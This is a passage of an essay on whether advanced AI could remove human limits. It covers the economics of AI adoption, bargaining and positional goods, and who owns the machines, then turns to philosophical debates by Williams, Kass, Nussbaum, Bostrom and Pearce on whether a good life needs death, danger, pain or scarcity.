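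Amodei worries that people who make poor decisions might refuse the technologies that would help them decide better, and fall further behind until they form an underclass. He is somewhat reassured that most people who complained about new technologies in the past eventually used them. He thinks refusal does the most lasting damage when a whole society refuses, as with nuclear power.

### How fast people take up a new tool

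People can also be slow to adopt a technology they don't object to. Narayanan and Kapoor made this delay central to their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish invention from innovation, which turns an invention into a useful product, and from diffusion, the social process by which people come to use it widely. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, making a legal research tool from it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

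Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stresses that, on this argument, AI's effects would be slow even if its capabilities rose quickly, since an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see that the delay does harm.

Caution is sometimes the right response. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

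They also cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024. It had spread faster than the personal computer, but people used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours. If AI made each of those hours 25 per cent more productive, total labour productivity would have risen by less than 1 per cent.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters who expect very rapid progress, quotes these figures and disputes what they show. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. It cites surveys that found 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. People can consult an AI much as they would an assistant, often without asking their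 employer.

All these surveys date from 2024 or 2025, before today's AI agents, so they probably understate current use. They also count anyone who uses AI at all, such as a doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan, which doesn't change how the hospital admits patients or orders drugs.

AI agents might spread faster than earlier tools because they can do some of the work of adoption themselves. An agent that uses a computer the way an employee does can work with old software, and once one copy has learned a company's procedures, every other copy can have that knowledge too. AI Futures Project expects AI companies to adopt new systems fastest, because they have the skills and face little regulation. It says that once these companies have superintelligence, they could use it to overcome other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might work, but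 if the officials have good reasons for their rules, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's respect for refusals.

The economist Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, offers a way to reconcile the two camps. A worker can try a chatbot alone, but to get the most from agents, a company has to change things many people share, such as contracts, lines of authority and liability rules. Bryan compares this with farming in 1885. A farmer could have guessed that electricity would light the kitchen and a car would make it easier to get to market. The larger gains came from tractors and electric pumps, which needed bigger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power lines. Thirty years later, many farmers still had few of these benefits.

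Bryan's account suggests that AI will spread quickly where one person can decide to use it, and slowly where many people have to agree. If a change needs approval from ten parties, and each is 90 per cent likely to give it, all ten will approve only about 35 per cent of the time. Approval can also take months, even if an AI agent prepares every application in a minute.

### Agreements that everyone would gain from

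Some problems persist even though everyone affected would benefit from solving them together. Economists attribute many of them to transaction costs, the effort of finding partners, negotiating terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. Bryan accepts that AI agents could in principle search, negotiate and measure much faster than people can. A thousand households might then agree to share the cost of a filter for a nearby factory, whereas today holding the meetings would cost more than the filter.

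Amodei hopes AI could also help citizens find compromises, make courts more impartial and ensure that people receive every public service the law entitles them to. The last idea addresses Sen's obstacle directly, but only for benefits that a legislature has already granted. Amodei calls his political ideas vague and says he is much less confident in them than in his predictions about biology. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise the more extreme hope that AI will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress.

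Better forecasting could make some agreements easier, although irreducible error limits how much it can help. For example, two countries might dispute territory worth 100 units when a war would do 20 units of damage to each. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 30 from fighting, so any division that gives each side more than 30 is better for both. But if one country puts its chance of victory at 80 per cent and the other puts its own at 70 per cent, they expect to gain 60 and 50, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. A forecast that both sides trusted could reconcile their expectations and make peace possible.

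Greater intelligence would not enable negotiators to reach every worthwhile deal. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only what an item is worth to themselves and can't be sure that a sale makes sense. Each has a reason to bluff. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, even if both people are perfectly rational, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy.

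The losses can be large. If each side's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible procedure completes a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. It misses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales and 16 per cent of the total gain. AI agents could avoid this result only by changing its assumptions, for example by proving their owners' true valuations, which many owners would not want.

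Bryan suggests that AI agents could write a 20,000-page contract covering more possibilities than any person could understand. He asks who would sign it, and whether that person should be liable for terms they can't follow.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot leave every problem to superintelligence, partly because some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion.

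Rival groups have more reason to agree to share the gains from superintelligence before they know who will control it. If two groups each have an even chance of controlling the first one, both might prefer a guaranteed half of an enormous gain to a gamble on all or nothing. Once one group has won, it has little to gain from sharing, and the loser has nothing to bargain with. A superintelligence could not give the winner a selfish reason to sign a treaty at that point, even if it drafted an excellent one.

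An early promise also does little good if nobody can enforce it later. Physical safeguards might help with enforcement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies that seeks a clear lead in AI and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support its strategy. Those countries would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing the benefits once it no longer needed their support.

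### Ten lakeside houses

Even perfect cooperation can't give everyone something that only a few can have. If a lake has ten houses on its shore and a hundred families each want one, ninety will go without. If every family becomes ten times richer and is still willing to spend the same share of its wealth, the same ten families get the houses at ten times the price, and the other ninety still go without.

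The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about goods of this kind in his 1970s book *Social Limits to Growth*. He compared the contest for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, Hirsch argued that as people grow richer, positional goods make up a larger part of what they want. People spend more time competing for them, and the goods take up a growing share of the economy.

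A family that earns 100 units might spend 70 on ordinary goods and 30 on housing by the lake. If its income rises to 1,000 and 200 units buy all the ordinary goods it wants, it can bid 800 for one of the same ten lakeside houses. If it does, the positional share of its spending rises from 30 to 80 per cent.

Greater intelligence might help engineers dig new lakes, or build a virtual one that looks as good as the original. That would satisfy families who want to live by the water, but not those who want to be among the few who do, because no invention could put all hundred families in the top ten.

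Bostrom discusses such contests in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book about what people would do if AI went extremely well. According to The Economist, he regards some of them as failures of coordination, because everyone would have time for better things if they all agreed to stop competing.

Such an agreement would help the families at the lake, but only up to a point. If each family works ten extra hours a week to outbid the others, agreeing to stop would save a thousand hours a week in total and need not change who gets a house. The families could also take turns, which would give each of them about five weeks a year by the water. But the ten families who could have won a year-round home would lose it, so they have a reason to reject the plan unless the others compensate them. Any family that secretly kept saving for a bid would also gain an advantage. AI could help design the rota and catch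 cheats, but the families would still have to consent to the agreement.

People could also come to care about other things, through ordinary changes in taste or by redesigning their desires. A hundred families with a hundred different hobbies could each be the best at something. This works only if each family cares more about its own contest than about the others, and doesn't need everyone to admire it at once. Some contests are also worth keeping for their own sake. The Economist notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997, so people can enjoy competing with one another even when a machine would beat them all.

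Besides status, people can have incompatible wants about land. Two peoples may each demand sole control of the same holy site, or one group may want to mine a valley that another wants to leave untouched. A skilful mediator can sometimes find that the two sides care most about different things, such as access and ownership, and work out an exchange. If both sides insist on exclusive control, no such exchange is possible. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since both sides in a conflict can use it.

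### Who owns the machines

Machines could in principle make enough necessities for everyone. But most working-age people now pay for food and housing with wages, and an economy that no longer needed their work could produce plenty without giving them any income.

Amodei expects human work to remain valuable for a while. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, the person who does the remaining 10 per cent gets much more done and may earn more. He thinks this advantage would end once AI could do nearly everything cheaply, and that the present economic system would then no longer make sense.

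Total wages can fall even when output rises sharply. If an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages, and output then rises to 1,000 while the wage share drops to 2 per cent, workers receive only 20 units. In this example, total wages fall whenever the wage share drops below 6 per cent. In Restrepo's model, the wage share shrinks towards zero.

In her 2026 review of the economics of advanced AI, Ruan argues that if machines do most of the work, wages no longer reliably give people a claim on what the economy produces. She treats distribution as part of how production and ownership work from the start, not as something to correct afterwards. She cites research by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation can widen wealth inequality because the owners of capital receive more of the gains. Her paper is conceptual, so it does not estimate how much anyone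 would lose.

A rough calculation shows what could happen if ownership stayed as it is. The *World Inequality Report 2022* found that the poorer half of the world's population received about 8.5 per cent of income and owned about 2 per cent of wealth. If world income rose tenfold and all of it went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the poorer half would receive 20 units for every 8.5 they receive now. Their average income would more than double, although their share of the total would fall by about three-quarters. People who own nothing would receive nothing. The calculation also overstates the gains of the poor, because the little they own is more likely to be a house or some animals than shares in a robot factory.

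In a world this rich, sharing would take only a small part of output. If average output per person reached the present American level of about $75,000, a tenth of it would provide everyone with $7,500 a year, almost four times today's output per person in sub-Saharan Africa. Amodei mentions a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. He also imagines an economy of AI systems that distributes resources to people according to some judgement rooted in human values. He offers no detailed plan and expects any solution to take a lot of experimentation.

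It is less certain that the owners would agree to share. Workers can strike today, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. People whose labour nobody needed would lose that leverage, though they would keep their votes where elections still decided who governs. Governments can also tax only what is within their jurisdiction, so a country without its own data centres or robot factories would depend on what other countries chose to send, as some tuberculosis programmes now depend on foreign donors.

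## Whether a good life needs some of the limits

Several philosophers think people could have long lives, safe streets and a fair share of plenty and still have lost something that made life good, because some of what people value depends on death, danger or need. If they are right, removing disease, accidents and scarcity could be possible in practice and still not be worth wanting. Much depends on which limit each argument defends, since an argument for keeping death does not justify keeping malaria.

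### Williams on endless life

The English philosopher Bernard Williams made the best-known case against living forever in his 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case". He took the title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that keeps her at the same biological age for 300 years. She comes to find life dull and empty, so she stops taking the elixir and dies.

Williams thought this would eventually happen to anyone. He distinguished two kinds of desire. People have conditional desires only because they are alive, as when they want water or air. Categorical desires, such as the wish to finish a novel or see one's children grow up, give them a reason to stay alive in the first place. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument roughly like this:

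1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire.
2. The person will then either become unbearably bored or develop quite different categorical desires.
3. Unbearable boredom gives a person no reason to go on living.
4. A future built on quite different desires gives the present person no reason to want it, because it would be too much like someone else's life.
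5. So nobody now has a reason to want to live beyond that point.

A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan supports the fourth step. A 20-year-old has an illness that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them about sixty more happy years, but they would come to hate the music they love, drop their closest friends and make plans that seem bizarre to them now. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people would hesitate or refuse, but cite no survey.

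John Martin Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin reject the first step because some projects have no end. Someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, since people keep writing new ones. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replies that a person could still lose interest. After billions of works of art, the next one would be new, but not in a way that could still engage anyone.

Fischer also distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which people want only once or a few times, from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest may be self-exhausting, but people can keep enjoying a favourite song if they don't hear it too often.

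Fischer's reply requires that repeating a pleasure cause no permanent loss of enjoyment, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose each hearing of a song halves its freshness, and half of the missing freshness returns every month. Someone who plays it daily will eventually get about 4 per cent of the original enjoyment from each hearing. Someone who plays it monthly will get about 67 per cent, and someone who plays it yearly more than 99.9 per cent, however long they live. But if each hearing also permanently removes 0.1 per cent of the remaining enjoyment, the yearly listener will have 93 per cent of the original after 70 years and less than 1 per cent after about 4,600.

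Nobody could detect so small a loss in an ordinary lifetime. The philosopher A. G. Gorman therefore defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, arguing that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them.

Forgetting might reduce boredom. Christopher Belshaw points out that a person who sees *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is bored partly because they remember the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds the idea of a life with such forgetting "nauseating", since people would keep losing their progress and starting again. His objection is about meaning, so it doesn't refute Belshaw's point about boredom.

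The third step is also open to doubt. Thaddeus Metz, who works on theories of meaning in life, asks people to imagine that Mother Teresa was bored every moment she spent helping the poor. Her life would still have had meaning because of the good she did.

Sophie-Grace Chappell argues against the fourth step by comparing a long life to a rope, whose threads overlap although none runs the whole length. On this view, a person of 30 would have reason to care about the person they gradually become by the age of 1,000. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly, and that slowly turning into a political extremist is no more attractive than doing it overnight.

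David Benatar's objection is the strongest. Small children have almost none of the categorical desires they will have as adults. One philosopher, for example, originally wanted to be a professional footballer. If step 4 were true, a child would have no reason to want to grow up, which is absurd. A defender of Williams would have to explain why a complete change of desires between the ages of 35 and 335 removes the reason to want that future, when a complete change between 5 and 35 does not.

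Gorman's point about betting remains, but it matters most if the choice to become immortal is final. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) describes an irreversible elixir that rules out suicide, and contrasts it with the play's elixir, which Makropulos could stop taking. Pereira and Timmerman would permit choosing immortality even if the choice were final, because refusing it risks missing infinite goodness. That reply is doubtful, since a gamble between infinite good and infinite harm has no well-defined expected value.

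Medicine against ageing would probably resemble Makropulos's elixir in that people who grew tired of life could stop taking it, so they would not risk eternal boredom. But they would have to decide when to die, which most people today never have to do.

*Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) argues that Fischer can't hold both that meaning belongs to a life as a whole and that immortal lives would be recognisably human. This objection is weaker for a life of 2,000 years, because such a life still ends and has a shape.

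### Kass on deadlines and children

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, objects to much shorter extensions of life. In his 2001 essay "L'Chaim and Its Limits", he asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis. He thinks that knowing their time is limited keeps people interested in life and makes them take it seriously. He also thinks death deepens their love of beautiful things that won't last, and makes it possible to give one's life for something.

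Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin partly answer the argument about deadlines. They distinguish true immortality, in which nothing can kill a person, from medical immortality, in which disease and ageing can't but accidents and murder can. Medically immortal people could never be sure of having more time, so they would still have a reason to hurry.

The risk of accidental death would be a weak reason not to put a project off. At 50 accidental deaths per 100,000 people a year, a year's delay carries only a 0.05 per cent risk of dying before doing it. But healthy 30-year-olds in rich countries today face a yearly risk of death of only roughly 0.1 per cent, and many work hard anyway, because they have rent to pay, are curious, or have somebody waiting for the result. Kass could reply that they also know they won't be 30 for long, and nobody can test how people would behave without that knowledge.

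His worry about children is harder to answer. He thinks that people who want to live forever are in effect refusing to make room for their successors. If the population stayed the same size and people lived for 2,000 years on average, fewer than 1 per cent would be under 18, compared with nearly 30 per cent today. Settling other planets could allow more births for a while, but otherwise a world without ageing would have almost no children, even if every adult enjoyed life.

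### Nussbaum on courage and generosity

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum opens her essay "Transcending Humanity" (1990) with Odysseus, who turns down a goddess's offer of immortality and sails home to his mortal wife. She thinks readers are right to want him to go. Her argument has these steps:

1. Courage requires a person to risk death or serious harm for something worthwhile.
2. Generosity requires a person to give away something they might need.
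3. Beings whom nothing could harm, and who needed nothing, could do neither.
4. Courage and generosity are among the best things in human life.
5. So a life without vulnerability would lack some of the best things in human life.

In an earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness*, Martha Nussbaum stated the first step: "There is no courage without the risk of death or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*). *And All Shall Be Changed* illustrates the second with the widow in Luke's gospel, who gives away a little when she has almost nothing. Ten dollars is a more generous gift from someone who has only ten than from someone who has a thousand.

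One reply is that courage is valuable mainly because dangers exist. People admire firefighters, but no one would start fires to keep them brave. By the same reasoning, losing courage would matter little in a world that no longer needed it. Nussbaum can answer that people also value courage for itself, and would think less of a life that never called for any. Both claims are plausible, so the loss of courage may be real but still worth accepting to remove the dangers.

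First Things' *Friendship and Tragedy* explains Nussbaum's view that courage, political commitment and love of friends expose good people to more loss than bad people. On that view, preserving danger for the sake of virtue would leave virtuous people to bear most of the harm.

Nussbaum doesn't oppose medicine or famine relief, and Pereira and Timmerman note that she has since softened her view of immortality. Her argument applies fully only to people whom nothing can hurt. People who didn't age could still drown, and their friends could still leave them. If the widow's gift is great because it is nearly everything she has, someone who risks 2,000 years of life to save a stranger may show more courage than anyone can today.

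### Four steps to a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom imagines limits being removed as far as possible. He assumes that AI goes extremely well and that the world reaches technological maturity, his term for a state in which control over nature is close to the maximum possible. The table sets out the stages.

| Stage | What people no longer have to do | What they still have to do |
|---|---|---|
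| Post-scarcity | Go without necessities | Some work, to make and run things |
| Post-work | Work at all for a living | Exercise, study, bring up children |
| Post-instrumental condition | Make an effort for any practical purpose | Find things worth doing for their own sake |
| Human nature open to redesign | Keep the body, moods and desires they were born with | Decide what to want |

In the second stage, a person with no job might fill the day with exercise and study, but most people do these things partly for their results. In the third stage, the post-instrumental world, tiny robots could keep muscles in condition during sleep, and an AI could add knowledge directly to the brain. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom applies this even to parents, arguing that if a machine nanny were better for a child in every way, parents who did the job themselves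 would always be doing some harm.

The example of parents assumes that care is a service that someone else could provide better. But a child may also want to be loved by a particular person, and a nanny can't provide that, however good it is. Similarly, people don't usually replace a friend when they meet someone funnier.

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks a culture that taught people to enjoy hobbies, art, sport and conversation could deal with it. He calls the loss of all practical purpose "deep redundancy", which raises the question of why anyone should do anything if a machine could always do it better.

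### Bostrom's answer in layers

His answer comes in layers, each for people the previous one doesn't satisfy. *Book Review*, an essay on the site Astral Codex Ten, goes through the layers in order.

The first layer is pleasure. At technological maturity, people could feel intense and varied joy all the time without harming themselves. Bostrom asks readers not to dismiss this kind of pleasure just because today's closest equivalents, such as drugs, are shabby.

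Someone who wants more than a pleasant feeling could seek richer experience by having their mind redesigned to appreciate art or scientific truths far beyond the grasp of any human today. Bostrom isn't sure that there would be enough interesting art to last a billion years, but he thinks the enjoyment of tea would last. He guesses that a person's 162,330th cup, drunk on their 200th birthday, might be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Fischer takes the same view of repeatable pleasures.

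A third layer consists of things people do for their own sake, such as walking the dog or playing cricket. For those who also need a goal and a chance of failure, Bostrom suggests artificial purpose, meaning tasks people set for themselves or one another. In one version, a person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, which gives the friend a real reason to climb it.

The last layer consists of purposes that come from ties to other people and to tradition. These purposes remain because they depend partly on who carries them out. A robot can't fast on Yom Kippur for somebody else, and only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her.

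Even so, some limits would remain. People might never again make a large and useful contribution that a machine couldn't have made. On Metz's theory, a meaningful life is directed towards the good in a way that produces value, and in a deep utopia people could no longer do that. Bostrom answers that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have better chances to do so than they have now. He also notes that their lives could be rich enough in other ways to make up for having less meaning.

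In a 2024 review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh one kind of value against another, so no one can tell whether a great deal of pleasure makes up for a little less meaning. Hammerton adds that Bostrom presents a plausible theory of meaning on which life in utopia does well, but doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories.

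*Book Review* suggests that even sport might not survive. If scientists could predict exactly how much anyone would lift, given their genes and training, a weightlifting contest would only confirm the forecast. If people could also redesign their bodies, nobody could say which advantages were unfair. Religion might also suffer. If superintelligence worked out which faith was true, worship could become as routine as paying taxes.

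The objection about sport is weaker than it looks, because in many sports chance and the opponents' choices would still affect the result, and no forecast could remove all error. A known answer doesn't always spoil the fun either, since a crossword has a solution before anyone starts it and solving it still takes thought.

Arena Magazine objects that the people Bostrom imagines are still too human. Anyone who could redesign themselves would change, and most inhabitants of such a world might not be human. Bostrom's layers are answers for minds like ours, so redesigned minds might not need them.

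### Games and chosen obstacles

Long before Bostrom, the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people who needed nothing would play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The easiest way for a golfer to get the ball in the hole would be to drop it in by hand. The rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts them because they make golf possible.

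A good life may need obstacles without needing the ones people have now. Suits's definition makes this distinction clear, but arguments for limits often miss it. Marathon runners choose to be exhausted, but few people would think a refugee who walks the same distance has gained the same good. If obstacles are valuable because people take them on freely, removing the imposed ones loses little, provided people can still choose others.

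Suits saw a difficulty with this himself. He imagined that some people in his utopia would want to build houses or do science as though the work were necessary. If they found out they were only playing, they might decide their lives weren't worth living. A carpenter may want to build houses because families need somewhere to live. A game of carpentry could offer the same work, but no family would need the house.

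Some good things in life depend on limits that nobody chose. The scientists who first worked out the structure of DNA gave people knowledge they lacked. Someone who works it out again as a puzzle, with the answer in a sealed envelope, can show equal skill but cannot add to what people know. Losing the chance to make such a discovery would matter more to some people than to others, but most people today never make one, and they do not seem to regard their lives as empty.

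### Whether pain does a job

The arguments for keeping death, danger and need don't obviously apply to suffering. Pearce wants people to keep their ups and downs but feel good even at their lowest, which he calls "gradients of lifelong bliss".

Pain has a job, which is to warn people of injury, and Pearce's proposal tries to preserve it. Suppose a person's experiences now run from −10 to +10, and redesign changes each score $x$ to

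$$y = 15 + \frac{x}{2}$$

The new scores run from 10 to 20. Touching a hot stove still feels worse than not touching it, so the person still has a reason to pull away. Someone who always chooses the option with the best average score would make the same choices on either scale, even when the outcomes are uncertain. But the differences between scores are half as large, so a small warning is easier to miss, and no experience is bad enough in itself to get the person's attention at once.

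People who can't feel pain show why the urgency of pain matters. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues traced the condition in three families from northern Pakistan to faults in the gene SCN9A. All six people they examined had badly bitten their lips or tongues as small children. Most had also had fractures or bone infections that nobody noticed at the time. The boy who first drew the researchers' attention used to put knives through his arms for an audience. He died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof.

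These people lacked the signal, so they don't show what a painless one would do. The surgeon Paul Brand came closer to testing that. He treated patients whose leprosy had destroyed their sense of pain, and his team built sensors that warned them with sounds or lights when they were hurting themselves. Patients often ignored the warnings. An electric shock worked better, but some patients switched the device off when they wanted to finish a task. A signal that people can ignore or turn off doesn't protect them as well as pain does.

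The case of Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, is more encouraging for Pearce. Doctors became curious about her when, in her mid-sixties, she needed almost no painkillers after hand surgery. In 2019, Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she had two genetic changes that raise the level of a natural chemical resembling the active ingredient in cannabis. She had felt little pain all her life and had brought up a family, and she scored the minimum on questionnaires for anxiety and depression.

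Her condition has also harmed her. She often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled her skin burning, and one of her hips was badly worn before anyone knew. She also reported frequent memory lapses. Her case shows that someone can live a long and cheerful life with very little pain or anxiety. But she is one person, and researchers found her because she had survived, unlike the boy in Pakistan.

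AI might make a safer replacement for pain, such as a device that automatically pulls a person's hand off a hot stove. Much present suffering also gives no useful warning. For example, an amputee may feel agony in a hand that is no longer there, and removing that pain would lose no information.

Grief is a harder case because it is not mainly a warning. If Pearce's redesign worked, someone whose husband died might fall from 18 to 15 on the new scale and still feel better than most people do today. Nussbaum would probably say that such a person had not fully loved him, since loving someone includes being vulnerable to that loss. Pearce could reply that love shows in how people treat one another while they are alive. No trial of the genetic change would settle whether grief is part of love or only a painful effect of it, because that is a question about values.

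### Removing every limit at once

Even if each limit were bad and removable, it would not follow that people could remove all of them together. A traveller can be in London at noon tomorrow, and can be in Tokyo at noon tomorrow, but can't be in both. Logicians write "it is possible that" as ◇, and the step that fails is

$$\Diamond A \;\text{and}\; \Diamond B \;\Rightarrow\; \Diamond (A \;\text{and}\; B)$$

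The number of possible conflicts rises quickly with the number of limits removed. Twenty limits make 190 pairs, so if only one pair in a hundred conflicted, there would be about two conflicts. Showing separately that medicine can end ageing, that robots can end toil and that redesign can end boredom does not show that all three can happen in the same world.

Some conflicts exist only because people's means are limited. Pearce describes mice that scientists gave extra copies of a brain receptor. The mice learned faster but were also more sensitive to pain, and blocking the receptor reduced both learning and pain. He suggests that a second genetic change could cancel the extra pain, though each change may bring new side effects. Greater intelligence could help with such conflicts because learning does not logically require pain.

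In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin wrote, "Some among the Great Goods cannot live together." He thought this was true of complete liberty and complete equality, and sometimes of justice and mercy. A judge who gives every offender exactly the punishment they deserve has shown none of them mercy. Berlin concluded that a perfect world, in which people have every good thing in full, is both unattainable and incoherent.

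Security and risk give a clear example. Bostrom briefly suggests zones without the machines that protect everyone elsewhere, for people who think a climb doesn't count unless they could die. *Book Review* asks what should happen if a climber there falls into a crevasse, regrets the choice and calls for help. If the machines would come, the danger was never quite real, but if they wouldn't, someone who could be saved dies begging for help. If 10,000 people a year climbed in such a zone and 1 per cent of them died, society couldn't prevent those 100 deaths and still let people take the risk.

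A defender of the vision can often avoid such conflicts by spreading the goods across different people or different times. Climbers could have danger while other people had safety, and a person with 2,000 years to live could be a hermit in one century and a parent in the next. Many choices now seem tragic largely because people have time for only one option, and long lives would ease them.

Spreading goods out over time doesn't work when one good requires a person to give up the alternatives permanently. Someone who promises lifelong loyalty to a partner can't leave after fifty years and still keep the promise. Parents can't keep no secrets about the world from a child and also give that child the wonder of not knowing. People would still lose something by choosing.

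Berlin's point rules out the most ambitious form of the vision, in which nobody lacks anything worth having. It is compatible with the modest form, a world without smallpox, hunger or early death. Liberty would still conflict with equality in that world, but it would be much better than a world with those harms as well.

### Changing what people want

Redesigning human nature might also resolve these conflicts. Zones without protection would be unnecessary if nobody wanted dangerous climbs, and Williams's first possibility would not arise if nobody felt boredom. But it is unclear whether such changes would solve the problem or only stop people from minding it.

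Counting satisfied wants can't settle whether a good life needs some limits. A person who has satisfied five of ten wants can reach 100 per cent by satisfying the other five or by losing them. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed a familiar form of losing wants in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Poor people sometimes stop wanting things they have no hope of getting, but few would say that this ends their poverty.

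Sometimes, though, the desire itself is the problem. A smoker who wants to stop craving cigarettes loses nothing when the craving goes, because it wasn't a response to some other problem that would remain. By contrast, a pill that ended a father's wish to find his missing daughter would make him calmer, but he would refuse it because she would still be missing.

Boredom could be of either kind. If it is only a spur that evolved to keep people exploring, then turning it off does no harm once nothing is left to explore. But boredom may also be a correct judgement that nothing new is worth doing. Changing the brain would then stop people from making that judgement, but the judgement would still be true. The same doubt applies to Bostrom's suggestion that people could adjust their standards of what is interesting whenever they run out of art.

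Redesign also brings back the second half of Williams's dilemma, because people who escape boredom by acquiring new desires may have very little in common with their earlier selves who chose the change. Benatar's example of children helps answer this objection if the changes are slow and each one makes sense to the person at the time, as most changes do when someone grows up. It helps less with a single operation that replaces everything a person cares about, which would be like McMahan's treatment but without an illness to justify it.

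Asking people after a redesign whether they are glad of it gives poor evidence, since the redesign itself can make them glad. People are fairer judges beforehand, but they don't know what the new life is like. A trial period would help only if the changed people kept enough of their old desires to make a real choice about going back.
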